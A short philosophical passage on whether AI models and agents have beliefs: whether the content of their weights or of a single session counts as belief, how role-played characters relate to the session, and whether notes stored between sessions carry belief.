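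The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong evidence. The information stored in a model's weights can't meet this condition, because the weights stay fixed while people use the model. But if a user tells the assistant that a plane is late, it can use the new time for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on Helton's view, a model might therefore have beliefs while it is processing a text, even if its stored information doesn't count as belief.

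If every session is a separate believer, the chat and the taxi order contradict each other no more than two strangers who disagree. But we could then explain away any contradiction by adding another believer, so we should require each session to be reasonably consistent within itself. If an assistant told the host "three" and then ordered his taxi for four in the same conversation, we would still have to explain the contradiction.

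Characters matter most when a model says things that don't affect the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to talk like a pirate who believes that the earth is flat, and then to plan a real voyage. If the agent plots the course on a globe, the flat earth was only part of the role. If it plans a route that would make sense only on a flat earth, the belief extends beyond the role, and there is little reason to attribute it to the pirate but not to the session.

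Agents that keep notes raise a further difficulty, because it is unclear what, if anything, holds a belief between their sessions. The host believed for days that the plane would land at three, even while he slept. An agent might save the landing time to a file on Monday and end its session. A new session might then read the file on Thursday and order the taxi. In between, only the file records the landing time, since the model's weights never contained it, and the file can't act by itself.
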